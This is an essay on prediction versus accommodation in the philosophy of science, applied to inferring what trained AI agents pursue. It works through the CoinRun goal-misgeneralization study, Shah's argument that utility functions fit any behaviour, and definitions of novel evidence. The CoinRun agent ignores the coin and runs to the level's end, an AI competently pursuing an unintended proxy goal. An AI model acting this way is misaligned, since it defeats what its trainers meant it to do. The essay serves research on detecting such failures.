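# Prediction and accommodation as evidence about what a trained agent is pursuing

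## What is a goal hypothesis, and why is one so easy to fit afterwards?

A hypothesis predicts a result if it matches the result without having been designed to, and accommodates the result if its author built it to fit. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether a predicted result supports a hypothesis more than an accommodated one does. The disagreement matters in practice for artificial intelligence, because developers train modern AI agents instead of writing goals into them line by line. In training, an algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network until its behaviour scores well. Researchers then look at what the agent does and try to infer what it is pursuing.

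The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform video game in which a program generates new levels. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a numerical reward. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else is rewarded. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put the coin at random places that the agent could reach. The agent got past the obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random starting points did the same.

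Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to move right rather than to move to the coin. Both goals led to the same behavior in training, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. They call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but its apparent goal differs from the one the reward represented.

"The agent is heading for the right-hand end of the level" is a goal hypothesis, a claim that a trained agent's behaviour aims at a stated outcome. Moving the coin made the experiment an out-of-distribution test, one that puts the agent in situations that differ systematically from those of its training. Suppose two researchers hold this hypothesis. One wrote it down before the test, having watched only training levels. The other watched the test, saw the agent run past the coin, and then looked for a goal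 that would explain it. The result was a prediction for the first researcher but an accommodation for the second, whose hypothesis is therefore a fitted one. Given that they have the same hypothesis and the same recording, does the hypothesis deserve more credence in the first case?

Real cases are less clear-cut. Somebody who decides to move the coin away from the wall has presumably guessed that the agent may not follow it, and whether that guess makes the result new for the hypothesis depends on which kind of novelty one means. But the question matters only if it is easy to fit a goal to behaviour. If hardly any goal could match what the agent did, finding one that does would be impressive whether it was found before or after the behaviour was observed.

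In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) argued that people attribute goals to an agent in order to predict what it will do in circumstances they have not yet seen. He compared two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks its move up in a giant stored table. If you reverse the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second loses to any half-competent opponent. The hypothesis "it is trying to win" therefore correctly predicts only the first program's play under the new rules, and an observer could not have told the two programs apart by watching ordinary games.

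### A utility function for every behaviour

The extreme case of cheap fitting comes from *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), also by Shah. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes according to how good they are, and an expected-utility maximiser chooses whatever has the highest utility on average. Take any agent at all, and let its policy be the rule that fixes its action after each possible history of the world. Then define:

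U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

Over T steps the agent collects 1 at each step, so T in all. A policy that departs from the agent's at any step gets 0 there and can get no more than 1 anywhere else, so it ends with at most T − 1. The agent therefore maximises U perfectly. (Where episodes can end early, as they do in CoinRun, the function needs a small repair, since a rival might depart once in order to prolong the episode and collect more later. Setting U to 0 at every step after the first departure closes that gap.)

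This argument holds whatever the agent does. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions. Each perfectly maximises some utility function. Shah was arguing against the idea that a very intelligent system must have goals because it must look like an expected-utility maximiser, a constraint he called vacuous.

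A stretch of a CoinRun level with ten points where the agent can go left or right has 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, possible courses. Each is the best possible course under some function of Shah's form, so the claim that the agent maximises one of these functions rules out none of them. A researcher can't tell before the run which function it will be, but can always find one that fits perfectly afterwards. Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, likened this to explaining an event by saying that a woman down the street is a witch and did it.

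Fernandez accepted the construction but proposed that a system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. One could predict the twitching robot with a short program that prints "twitch" over and over, or with a much longer one that models the whole world and searches for the action with the highest utility. The longer program forecasts no better, so on this proposal the robot has no goal. A chess program does have one, because asking what one would do to win predicts its moves far more quickly than working through the code by hand. Shah objected that the criterion counts too many things as goal-directed, since for many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it wants something. That seems right, and it means that the criterion depends partly on who is doing the predicting. But the criterion still judges a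 goal hypothesis by how well it helps to forecast behaviour, and a utility function that can fit any behaviour doesn't help with that.

A goal hypothesis as defined above is not quite so empty, because it specifies an outcome without referring to whatever the agent happens to do. An agent that turned back halfway would have been evidence against "heading for the right-hand end". But adding clauses to a hypothesis can gradually turn it into something like Shah's function. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it less often than that, even when every training level had the coin at the end. "Moves right, with a slight pull towards coins" therefore fits the results better than "moves right and takes no notice of coins". Once the results are known, such clauses are easy to add, and more could be added to account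 for any levels where the agent turned back.

### Goals that agree in training

Many ordinary goals fit everything an agent did in training, even without added clauses. The table shows what four candidate goals imply the agent will do in CoinRun, assuming it sees the level correctly and is competent. The last column describes an imaginary level.

| Candidate goal | Training level, coin at the end wall | Test level, coin elsewhere | Coin elsewhere, and a second tall wall halfway |
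|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Runs to the right-hand end | Runs to the coin | Runs to the coin |
| Move right | Runs to the right-hand end | Runs to the right-hand end | Runs to the right-hand end |
| Reach a tall, left-facing wall | Runs to the right-hand end | Runs to the right-hand end | Stops at the wall halfway |
| Shah's function, filled in from the run | Whatever the agent did | Whatever the agent did | Whatever the agent did |

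The training levels do not separate any of these. The test separates the coin from the rest, and that is all it does. Langosco and colleagues said as much: they named the wall as another objective that would explain the behaviour, and wrote that for their purposes it was enough to show that a plausible substitute for the coin existed. (They went on to further tests, which favoured "move right" over the wall.)

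The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to recover a reward function from behaviour. Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction from 2016 work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. Some reward functions lead to the same behaviour everywhere, for example when one is double the other, so choosing the wrong one is harmless. Others would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but the observer has seen the agent only in places where the behaviour would be the same. CoinRun is an example of this second kind, where a wrong choice leads to wrong forecasts.

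By Bayes' rule, the odds between two goals after an observation equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two goals. If both goals make the training behaviour equally probable, that ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. So if "move right" and "reach the coin" start at even odds, they are still at even odds after a million training levels. Only prior opinion about which goals an agent is likely to acquire can favour one of them, and Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define.

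Varying the situations does help, either in the test or in training. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it in the test. Moving right no longer reliably earned the reward in those levels, so it was no longer a perfect substitute for going for the coin. In principle, an observer who can design enough environments can identify an agent's goal completely. But according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the observer must see everything relevant and be free to intervene, and the agent must maximise its utility optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments. Agents built on language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

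### Beliefs and competence

The table relied on the assumption that the agent sees the level correctly and is competent. A goal predicts behaviour only when combined with auxiliary assumptions like these about the agent's beliefs, perception or competence. Choosing these assumptions afterwards gives a second way to fit a goal to the behaviour, and it can make a goal that the test seemed to have eliminated consistent with the result again.

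Someone can keep the hypothesis "reach the coin", even though the agent ran straight past the coin, by changing what they assume the agent believes. Every coin in its training lay at the right-hand end, so perhaps the agent learned that this is where coins are and does not recognise one anywhere else. Langosco and colleagues introduce goal misgeneralization with an agent that may fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. An agent that pursues the coin under this mistaken belief runs to the right-hand end, exactly as an agent that simply moves right would.

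Observers have less freedom in attributing goals to animals, because biologists have a fair idea of the basic drives: feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts this with language models, where the observer is often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs and has only the behaviour to infer them from. Many attributions of goals and beliefs then predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone cares about, and there may be no fact about which is true. The obvious candidate for a known drive in a language model, reducing the error that training penalises, is too abstract to be much use as a psychological goal.

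Researchers who want definite answers have to fix the auxiliary assumptions in advance. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a system that infers an agent's desires, beliefs and goal from its path. The system chooses among sets of goals and beliefs that its designers drew up beforehand. They also assume that the agent has a single goal per episode, doesn't change its beliefs, and takes close to the shortest route. Even so, the early part of a path fits several explanations. And if the agent took very roundabout routes, we could not infer its goal from its path at all.

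The agent's competence is the easiest assumption to adjust, and we can calculate how much adjusting it improves the fit. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how well a utility function predicts an agent's choices. In its example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The paper compares this mouse with a model mouse that favours cheese with a strength β, the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the model mouse moves at random, and as β grows it moves towards the cheese more reliably. The score is the average log probability the model assigns to the real mouse's moves, minus the same average for a coin toss. The best-fitting value is β = log 2, at which the model mouse also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A real mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score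 0.69.

The procedure chooses β after the mouse has moved. If a researcher had predicted beforehand that the mouse would go for the cheese 95% of the time, the same behaviour would have scored 0.05 instead of 0.19. A prediction of 99% would have scored −0.24, which is worse than tossing a coin. The mouse and the goal, cheese, are the same in all three cases. Because β can be negative, a mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, though MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could add a minus sign to the score in such cases.

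Leaving β, the agent's level of competence, adjustable is reasonable, because otherwise only flawless agents would count as having goals. One adjustable number gives the method little freedom to fit hundreds of observed choices. The method has more freedom when the goal is unknown, because it then searches a whole class of utility functions as well as every level of competence, and selects the combination that best predicts the choices.

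### Probable and predictive

In January 2023 Shah responded to difficulties like these by setting two conditions on the word "objective". People who argue that AI could be dangerous often assume that a future system will have an objective, and infer from it what the system will do in new situations. Shah asked for a notion of objective that is both probable, meaning that we have good reason now to expect future deep-learning systems to have an objective in this sense, and predictive, meaning that knowing the objective would let us forecast behaviour in novel situations. He went through the candidates and found none that met both conditions.

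One candidate for the agent's goal is the reward function used in training. That function certainly exists, but it poorly predicts what the agent will do in new situations. Current systems mostly fail to act competently in those situations, and sometimes, as in CoinRun, they competently pursue something else.

We can instead look inside the network. If a large circuit there evaluated outcomes by some metric and chose actions accordingly, we could predict a lot of the agent's behaviour from that metric. Shah saw no strong argument that training produces such a circuit. He imagined an agent that knows a lot about the world and is then trained to solve mazes. Several different algorithms would work, and all of them seem simple, so the known tendency of neural networks towards simple solutions doesn't show that training would produce the one with the metric. The claim that the network does something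 loosely like optimising towards a goal is much easier to believe, but much less follows from it. AlphaZero keeps finding moves that win at Go, so it makes sense to call winning its objective. In general, though, such a description holds for the kind of inputs on which people observed the behaviour, and need not hold for others.

That leaves objectives inferred from behaviour. A function that the agent maximises in every possible situation may be the one that fits any behaviour, which every system has and which predicts nothing. A simple function, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would allow predictions, but there is no strong reason to expect that the agent has one. A function that describes the agent's behaviour in training is easy to find, but many other functions match it in training and differ elsewhere, which was the problem in CoinRun.

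Shah found the stories about objectives plausible and objected only to confidence in them. He allowed that later research might make confident forecasts possible, and that some are already easy, such as the forecast that the language model GPT-3 will continue in English when given an English sentence it has never seen. He advised leaving out the objective and saying what the system tended to do in training, what one expects it to do in a given new situation, and why. For CoinRun, that might read, "In training the agent always ran to the right-hand end. If we move the coin, I expect it to run there still, because the position of the coin never varied and a direction is easier to learn than an object." It is hard to write a statement in this form after the fact without noticing, and others can challenge the reason because it is stated.

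One reply was that, by the same argument, we couldn't say that people have goals either, which would be absurd because talk of motives predicts human behaviour so well. Shah agreed that nobody should give it up for humans, but pointed to the unspoken context it relies on. When someone says that Alice is trying to advance in her career, listeners know this doesn't mean she will sacrifice everything else to it. We can also draw on introspection and long experience of other people, neither of which is available for a new kind of AI. Asked about aliens who had landed yesterday, Shah said he would rather predict their behaviour directly too. He added that experience with AI systems will accumulate. His position seems the stronger one, at least for agents this unfamiliar, because we trust talk of human goals on the basis of countless successful predictions, and we have no such record for a newly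 trained agent.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement instead captures how well a formal model fits the system. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is equally good there, so a mouse that wanders about is indistinguishable from one searching for cheese. In another, the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random movement again looks optimal. These examples only slightly weaken the case for goal hypotheses, since an experimenter can choose a test in which the agent's choices affect how well it does.

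Rajcic and Søgaard's point about granularity is harder to escape. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might or might not go for cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. If a list of propositions describes one goal, adding a proposition describes a narrower one, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which of the two a system is pursuing. A forecast can survive some of this vagueness because the broad and narrow goals lead to the same behavior in most situations, but it can't survive a test where they lead to different behavior. If a mouse ignores a new kind of cheese, that refutes "it wants cheese" but not "it wants the cheese it knows". A researcher who wrote only "cheese" beforehand could later say that they had meant the narrower goal all along.

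## When does a test result count as new for a goal hypothesis?

When someone hears about a result before settling on a hypothesis, or half remembers it from a talk, it is unclear whether the result was new for the hypothesis it fits. Philosophers of science have proposed several definitions of novelty since the 1960s, and the early ones lost support because they misclassified well-known cases from the history of science.

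### From dates to use

Karl Popper wrote in 1963 that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one we would have expected to fail if we had not known the theory. Imre Lakatos built on this by describing science as a competition between research programmes, in which each new version of a programme has to predict a new fact. He first called a fact new if it was "hitherto unexpected". Carrier points out in *On Novel Facts* (1988) that this is a strong requirement, because scientists must both be unaware of the fact and think it improbable. Novelty in this sense is temporal, meaning that nobody knew the result when the theorist stated the hypothesis.

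Mercury's orbit is a problem for this definition. The planet's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifts slightly with every orbit. By 1895 astronomers had found that it shifts about 41 seconds of arc per century more than the pull of the other planets can explain. (A second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree.) In November 1915 Einstein derived a figure of 43 from general relativity, his new theory of gravitation. Physicists take this as very strong support for the theory. But they had known about the anomaly for decades, so under the temporal definition it could not support general relativity at all.

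Lakatos tried to include such cases by also counting an old fact as new if a theory explains it in a new way. Elie Zahar replied in 1973 that nearly every fact would then count as new, because a new theory changes the concepts scientists use to state old facts. He proposed instead that a fact is new for a hypothesis if it was not part of the problem the theorist was trying to solve. Michael Gardner later called this problem-novelty. He also noticed that Zahar's treatment of Mercury relied on a different idea, which Gardner called use-novelty, that Einstein had not used the anomaly to build his theory.

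Mercury shows why the difference matters. Vincenzo Fano recounts the history in a chapter of Ternullo and Antonelli's collection *Artificial Minds, Realism and Evidence in Science* (2025). Einstein wrote in a letter of 1907 that he was working on the anomaly. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated the shift from a draft of the new theory and got the wrong figure, which Einstein later recalled as one of his reasons for abandoning the draft. The anomaly was therefore part of his problem, so it isn't problem-novel. But Einstein derived the final equations from general principles, such as the local equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and did not adjust them to yield 43 arcseconds per century. Fano does allow that the anomaly shaped Einstein's thinking a little, because while calculating Mercury's orbit he realised that space need not be flat where gravity is weak.

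Fano distinguishes adjusting a theory until it yields the evidence from building it on other grounds and accepting it only if it explains the evidence. Einstein used Mercury's orbit in the second way, so the result is use-novel. The distinction works well enough in physics, where a new theory of gravitation takes years to construct, but less well for goals, because a researcher can list fifty candidate goals in an afternoon and discard each one that fails the test. If one is left, the researcher has used the result to choose it just as surely as if they had adjusted a single goal to match.

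Most philosophers now count data as new for a hypothesis if it was not used to construct that hypothesis. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives the usual reason that any advantage of prediction is also present when a scientist already had the data but did not use it to construct the hypothesis.

### The theorist's private history

Alan Musgrave objected in 1974 that Zahar's approach makes the assessment of a theory depend on the biography of the scientist who proposed it. Two scientists might reach the same theory by different routes, and the same evidence would then support it in one case but not in the other. Jarrett Leplin wrote that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions "do not seem to relate to the epistemic standing of his theory". Robin Collins and several others have made similar comments. How someone arrived at a hypothesis doesn't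 change its content or whether the facts fit it.

Carrier adds that it may be impossible to find out how a scientist arrived at a theory. Historians disagree, for example, about what led Lavoisier to the oxygen theory of combustion. If he started from the gas released when chemists turn a metal's calx back into metal, that gas can't count as support for the theory, but the weight metals gain when they burn can. If he started from the weight gain, only the gas can count. Chemists therefore couldn't tell which finding supported the theory until historians agreed on how he reached it.

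Gardner counted a result as new if the person who constructed the theory did not know it at the time. If the theorist did know it, others can't easily tell whether the theorist tailored the theory to it, and the theorist may not be able to tell either. Gardner therefore took what the theorist knew as the best available check. Carrier objected that others can repeat an experiment but have to take the theorist's word for what he or she didn't know, and that the definition seems to make ignorance a merit.

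Gardner considered lying about this close to fabricating data. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, describe a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, fits a theory to it, and then publicly claims to predict it. They think such deception is rare. AI researchers probably often see evidence before predicting it without meaning to deceive anyone, because anyone who has the agent on their own computer can run a trial in minutes and may not think of it as peeking.

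We need to know whether a test result guided the choice of goal hypothesis because we lack a good prior over the goals that training produces. If we could judge directly how plausible each goal was before the test, the objection from private history would settle the matter, since the order in which someone read the files doesn't affect whether a hypothesis is true. What the researcher knew is only indirect evidence of whether the result guided the choice.

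### Needed, endorsed or unlike

Some philosophers kept the idea of use but tried to define it without appeal to the scientist's biography. The case of Copernicus shows why this is attractive. Seen from the Earth, the planets sometimes stop and move backwards against the stars. Copernicus certainly set out to explain this, and Neil Thomason objected in 1992 that, on a criterion like Zahar's, it therefore could not strongly support his system. But backward motion follows directly from the idea that the Earth and the planets circle the Sun, because a planet seems to reverse when the Earth overtakes it or it overtakes the Earth. Astronomers who held that the Earth was stationary had to add a special circular motion to get the same effect.

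John Worrall counts a result as new if the theorist didn't need it to build the theory, for instance to set an adjustable quantity. A result the theorist did use is still new if the theorist could have reached the theory without it. Mario Alai calls needing a result in this way essential use.

Leplin's version requires that the reasoning that leads to the theory can be reconstructed without citing the result, and that no other theory available at the time gives a viable reason to expect the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes objections to both conditions. Richard Healey argued that the weakest premises that yield a theory may always contain the result as one half of an "either/or" statement, in which case no result is ever new. James Ladyman argued that the second condition arbitrarily favours whichever theory came first. The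 second condition would also be very hard to meet for hypotheses about goals. For example, the result of moving the coin in CoinRun would fail it as soon as somebody suggested that the agent was looking for a tall wall.

Vincenzo Crupi, in another chapter of Ternullo and Antonelli's collection, proposes a criterion that makes no reference to the theorist. A fact F strongly confirms a theory T if F follows from T together with some other observed facts E, F does not follow from T alone, and E and F are logically independent. The hypothesis that an agent is heading for the right-hand end easily meets this criterion because, assuming the agent is competent, the goal and the layout of a level together imply where it will finish, and neither does so alone.

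Crupi admits that a theory can also pass by containing the rule "if E, then F", and sets such cases aside as frivolous, but they matter in goal attribution. The utility function that Rohin Shah constructs to fit any behaviour is a long list of such rules, each copied from what the agent does in one situation. We need some other way to exclude that function before we can use a purely logical definition on agents.

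Eric Barnes also defined newness relative to a person, but he argued that it depends on the person's basis for endorsing a theory rather than on how they constructed it, because people can discover good theories in many odd ways. A result is new relative to a particular scientist if the scientist publicly gave the theory a high probability on evidence that did not include observations of that result. Endorsement comes in degrees, so somebody who endorses a theory more strongly also predicts its consequences more strongly. Barnes thinks that a person's endorsement is itself evidence for the theory to those who trust that person.

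Finally, Alai (2013), in *Novel Predictions and the No Miracle Argument*, combined essential use with two other conditions. The theorist must not have needed the result to build the theory or to choose its auxiliary assumptions. The result must also have been improbable beforehand, and it must differ in kind from the data the theorist did need, so that nobody could get from those data to the result by ordinary generalisation. Alai calls this functional novelty, and it comes in degrees because improbability and difference do.

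Fano tests these conditions on Mercury and finds that the demand for improbability must be revised, since everybody already accepted the anomaly in 1915. He suggests it was instead improbable that equations constructed without using the anomaly would yield its value. He compares this to a procedure that draws one of a hundred possible lines across a plane without using the location of a point marked there. If only one of the lines passes through the point, the procedure has a 1% chance of drawing it, so a hit is strong evidence about how the line was chosen. The same revision works for goals. Even if people have known for years what an agent did in a test, it can still be surprising that a goal worked out from training alone matches it.

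### One agent, four researchers

Suppose an agent learns to fetch a red box in a simulated warehouse. In every training level, the box stands under a lamp. The test has a hundred levels of ten rooms each, with the lamp and the box in different rooms. The agent goes to the lamp in 90 of the levels. Four researchers end up with the hypothesis that the agent is heading for the lamp.

Ruth states the hypothesis and forecasts the test result before anyone runs the test. Tom works out the hypothesis from recordings of the training levels, not knowing that another laboratory has already published the result. Hanna downloads the published recordings of the test without reading the paper, fits the hypothesis to fifty of the test levels, and checks it on the other fifty. Oskar, who has not seen the result, gives a language model the agent's training record and asks it what the agent is pursuing. He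 adopts its answer, but the model's training text may have included the paper.

| Definition | Ruth | Tom | Hanna (the other fifty levels) | Oskar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal: nobody knew the result | New | Not new | Not new | Not new |
| Problem-novelty: the result lay outside the problem to be solved | New | New | Not new | New |
| Gardner's definition: whoever built the hypothesis did not know the result | New | New | New | Unclear |
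| Use-novelty: whoever built the hypothesis did not use the result | New | New | New | Unclear |
| Endorsement: the backer did not rely on the result | New | New | New if she backed the goal before checking | New if he has reasons of his own |

Tom's case counts against the temporal definition. If the other laboratory had published a month later, his hypothesis would have predicted the result, but his reasoning would have been the same. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, describes a theorist in nearly the same position and concludes that such an accident of timing could not affect how strongly the evidence supports the theory.

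Problem-novelty gives the wrong answer for both Hanna and Oskar. Hanna wanted to know what the agent does when lamp and box are apart. All hundred levels belong to that problem, so none counts as new for her, even though she can't have tailored her hypothesis to recordings she hadn't opened. Oskar asked only about training, so the test result counts as new for him even if the model copied the answer from the paper.

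A result can be new by Barnes's definition even if the paper indirectly influenced Oskar's choice of goal. Suppose he publicly backs the lamp because he notices that the agent can see it from the door of each room but can see the box only from close up. The result is then new relative to him, whatever the model had read. But it is easy to find reasons for a goal once somebody has named it. There are good reasons for the box too, since the agent earned its reward only by fetching it. Had the model said "the box", Oskar might have backed that with equal conviction. If the paper determined the model's answer, it also determined which goal Oskar looked for reasons to believe.

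Worrall's definition is missing from the table because it gives the same answer for all four researchers. They have the same hypothesis, training record and result, so either all of them needed the result or none did. Arguably none did, since one can infer from the training record alone that the goal is the lamp. But one can just as easily infer that it is the box or the brightest patch of floor. Somebody who watched the test first and then constructed an argument from the training record would satisfy Worrall's definition as well as Ruth does. This makes the definition too permissive for hypotheses about goals, because the training record usually fits several goals and the danger is that a researcher uses the result to choose one.

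Goal attribution therefore needs use-novelty for everything that went into the forecast, including the choice between candidate goals, any added clauses, how broadly the researcher reads the goal, and the auxiliary assumptions that Alai mentions. Suppose Ruth explains the ten levels where the agent did not go to the lamp by saying that shelves hid it. The result is still new for her claim about the lamp, but not for her claim about the shelves, which she would have to test on other levels.

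Use-novelty doesn't determine how strongly a new result supports a hypothesis, but Alai's other two conditions help with this. Suppose the agent went to the lamp in 45 of the 50 levels that Hanna watched. Anyone who had counted would expect it to do so in about nine out of ten of the remaining levels, without any view about its goals. An observer undecided between lamp and box would have given the lamp room a probability of 1/2, and one with no idea at all would have given it 1/10. By Bayes' rule, an event that an observer expected with probability p can multiply their credence in a hypothesis by at most 1/p. A visit to the lamp in a single level can therefore multiply credence by at most about 1.1 for Hanna, 2 for the undecided observer and 10 for the one with no idea.

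Hanna's check has some value. Crupi likens this kind of support to cross-validation, in which statisticians fit a model to part of their data and test it on the rest, to guard against fitting the quirks of one batch. If Hanna had added clauses about shelves or distances, checking the other fifty levels could show that those clauses fit only the first fifty. But she can't use those levels to determine whether the agent wants the lamp or the brightest patch of floor, because the two coincide in all hundred levels. Ruth and Tom learned more about the agent because their whole test differed in kind from what they had worked with.

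Oskar doesn't know which case he is in. Dellsén notes that an evaluator can act only on what they have been told about whether a scientist predicted a result, and that this information may be wrong or deceitful. Oskar could honestly tell his readers that the result was new and still be wrong. Asking the model what it has read would be no better than taking a theorist's word for it. Douglas and Magnus suggest that when it is hard to tell, we should presume accommodation, which is still some evidence. That seems the right default for goals that language models propose.

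Syrjänen observes that temporal novelty may not matter in itself, but it is a uniquely clear guarantee of use-novelty, because a theorist can't have used what nobody knew. Oskar could also build levels in which a skylight makes one patch of floor brighter than anything under the lamp, and ask the model for a forecast before running the agent in them. The model couldn't have got the result from a paper, and an agent that wants the lamp would go to a different place from one that wants the brightest floor.

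## Can the same result support a fitted hypothesis as much as a predicted one?

Ruth forecast that the agent in the warehouse would go to the lamp, and it did. The result was new for her hypothesis on every definition, but that doesn't settle whether newness strengthens the support. Strong predictivists think a result supports a hypothesis more when the hypothesis predicted it than when somebody fitted the hypothesis to it, and that this difference matters in itself. Weak predictivists think only that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that supports the hypothesis, such as good reasons for proposing it. The case against strong predictivism is nearly as old as the debate, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to check most of it.

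### Whewell, Mill and Keynes

In the 1840s the English philosopher William Whewell argued that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance and must therefore be true. He had in mind the wave theory of light, which had led to remarkable predictions. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientific thinkers should give them any weight. Mill thought a match between theory and fact supported the theory equally well whichever came first.

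Whewell's argument has a gap, because a forecast can succeed without either luck or a true hypothesis. Somebody who thought the CoinRun agent was heading for the right-hand end could have correctly predicted that it would run past the coin, even if the agent was really looking for a tall wall. The success would not be luck, since the wall is at the right-hand end, but the hypothesis would be false.

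In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the peculiar virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and explained why prediction still seems so impressive. People who propose a hypothesis before they have the data usually have some reason for it, drawn from what they already know. If the data then fit it, the hypothesis is supported by both that reason and the data, whereas a hypothesis made up to fit the data may have only the data. But if the hypothesis was merely a guess, Keynes wrote, happening to come first adds nothing to its value.

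A researcher who forecasts that the agent will run past the coin probably has a reason, such as the coin's fixed position in training. That reason supports the hypothesis equally well whether someone thinks of it before the test or a week after. A researcher who made the same forecast by rolling a die would have no such reason. Keynes therefore explains why we respect forecasts without giving any evidential weight to the order of events itself. Dellsén adds that no current theory of justification gives any weight to how a hypothesis originated.

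### Giere's argument and Howson's urn

In *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses*, Giere sided with Whewell and defended the much stronger claim that a hypothesis gets no support from data it was built to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the null support thesis.

Giere's main example is a prize that the French Academy of Sciences offered in 1818 for work on diffraction, the spreading of light around the edges of objects. Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave model that gave the right pattern for light passing a straight edge. Most of the judges favoured the rival theory that light consists of particles. One of them, Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a round disk should have a bright spot at its centre. Nobody involved seems to have expected such a spot, but François Arago did the experiment and found it, and the judges awarded Fresnel the prize.

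Giere thought they were right to be moved by the spot and not by the straight edge. Fresnel would not have considered a model that got the straight edge wrong, so whatever he submitted was bound to fit it, whether or not the model was correct for diffraction in general. That fit could not have exposed a false model, but the disk experiment could have, because it had played no part in his choice of model. For Giere, the spot would have tested the model just as well if someone had seen it a century earlier and Fresnel had never heard of it.

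The philosopher Colin Howson objected that Giere had confused an experiment with its outcome. An experiment on a straight edge can turn out in several ways, some of which would have contradicted the model Fresnel submitted. With such a result, Fresnel would no doubt have submitted a different model, but the original still would not have fit.

Howson (2007), in *Reply to Hudson*, also gives a simple counterexample to the null support thesis. An urn contains only black and white balls. You take them all out, count r white and s black, and conclude that the proportion of white balls in the urn was r/(r + s). You built this hypothesis to fit the data, yet no hypothesis could have better support, because the data entail it. In an earlier version, you draw tickets from an urn many times, putting each one back, and estimate the proportion of black tickets to within a small margin. The data don't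 entail this estimate, but by ordinary statistical standards they support it very well.

We can construct a similar case for goals. Suppose a company has five robots, thorough tests have shown that each pursues blocks of a different colour, and the robots' labels have since fallen off. We put one robot in a room with blocks of all five colours, and it fetches a blue block twenty times in a row. "This robot is after blue blocks" is a fitted hypothesis, but we would have no good reason to doubt it. As with the urn, the inference is safe because we already know the possibilities, which we rarely do for a newly trained agent.

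Dellsén describes another awkward consequence of the null support thesis. Suppose a scientist's hypothesis predicted fifty results, and the scientist then amended it to fit a fifty-first. Since the scientist designed the amended version to fit all fifty-one results, the thesis implies that none of them supports it. The first fifty still support the original hypothesis, even though it may conflict with the fifty-first.

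Giere might answer that he was judging procedures for arriving at hypotheses, not individual hypotheses. The urn would still be a counterexample, because counting every ball cannot produce a false proportion, whereas trying fifty candidate goals until one fits a single test easily can end in the wrong goal. Support therefore depends on how likely the procedure was to produce a false hypothesis, which is the idea behind Deborah Mayo's account of severe tests, and some ways of fitting a hypothesis to data are unlikely to produce a false one.

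### Old evidence

Bayesians measure support by how much the evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis. In 1980 Clark Glymour argued that they can't allow known evidence to support anything. By Bayes' rule,

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

The problem of old evidence arises when you already know a piece of evidence E. Its probability for you is then 1, and so is its probability given a hypothesis H, which means that P(H | E) = P(H) and E doesn't support H. By this reasoning, Mercury's orbit could not support general relativity in 1915, and a recording you have already watched can't support any hypothesis about the agent in it.

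Howson at first replied that we should calculate with the probabilities we would have had if we had not known E to be true. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, thought it extremely tricky to make sense of what somebody would have believed in that case. Howson eventually gave up this reply. In *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), he observes that known evidence is sometimes too entangled with our other beliefs to remove cleanly. He also thinks the reply is inconsistent for anyone who treats probabilities as a person's current degrees of belief, because a person who knows E is certain of it.

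He now answers that a probability relates a claim to a stated body of information, much as a valid argument relates a conclusion to its premises, and doesn't depend on who knows what. How E changes the odds of H then depends only on how probable E is if H is true and how probable E is if H is false.

General relativity's figure for the precession of Mercury's orbit lies within the astronomers' margin of error, so the measured value has a probability of about 1 given that theory. Its probability is tiny given classical physics, the only serious rival at the time. Both probabilities follow from what the theories imply, so they are the same whether or not the physicist calculating them already knows the measurement. The measurement therefore strongly supports general relativity, provided the theory was not wildly implausible to begin with.

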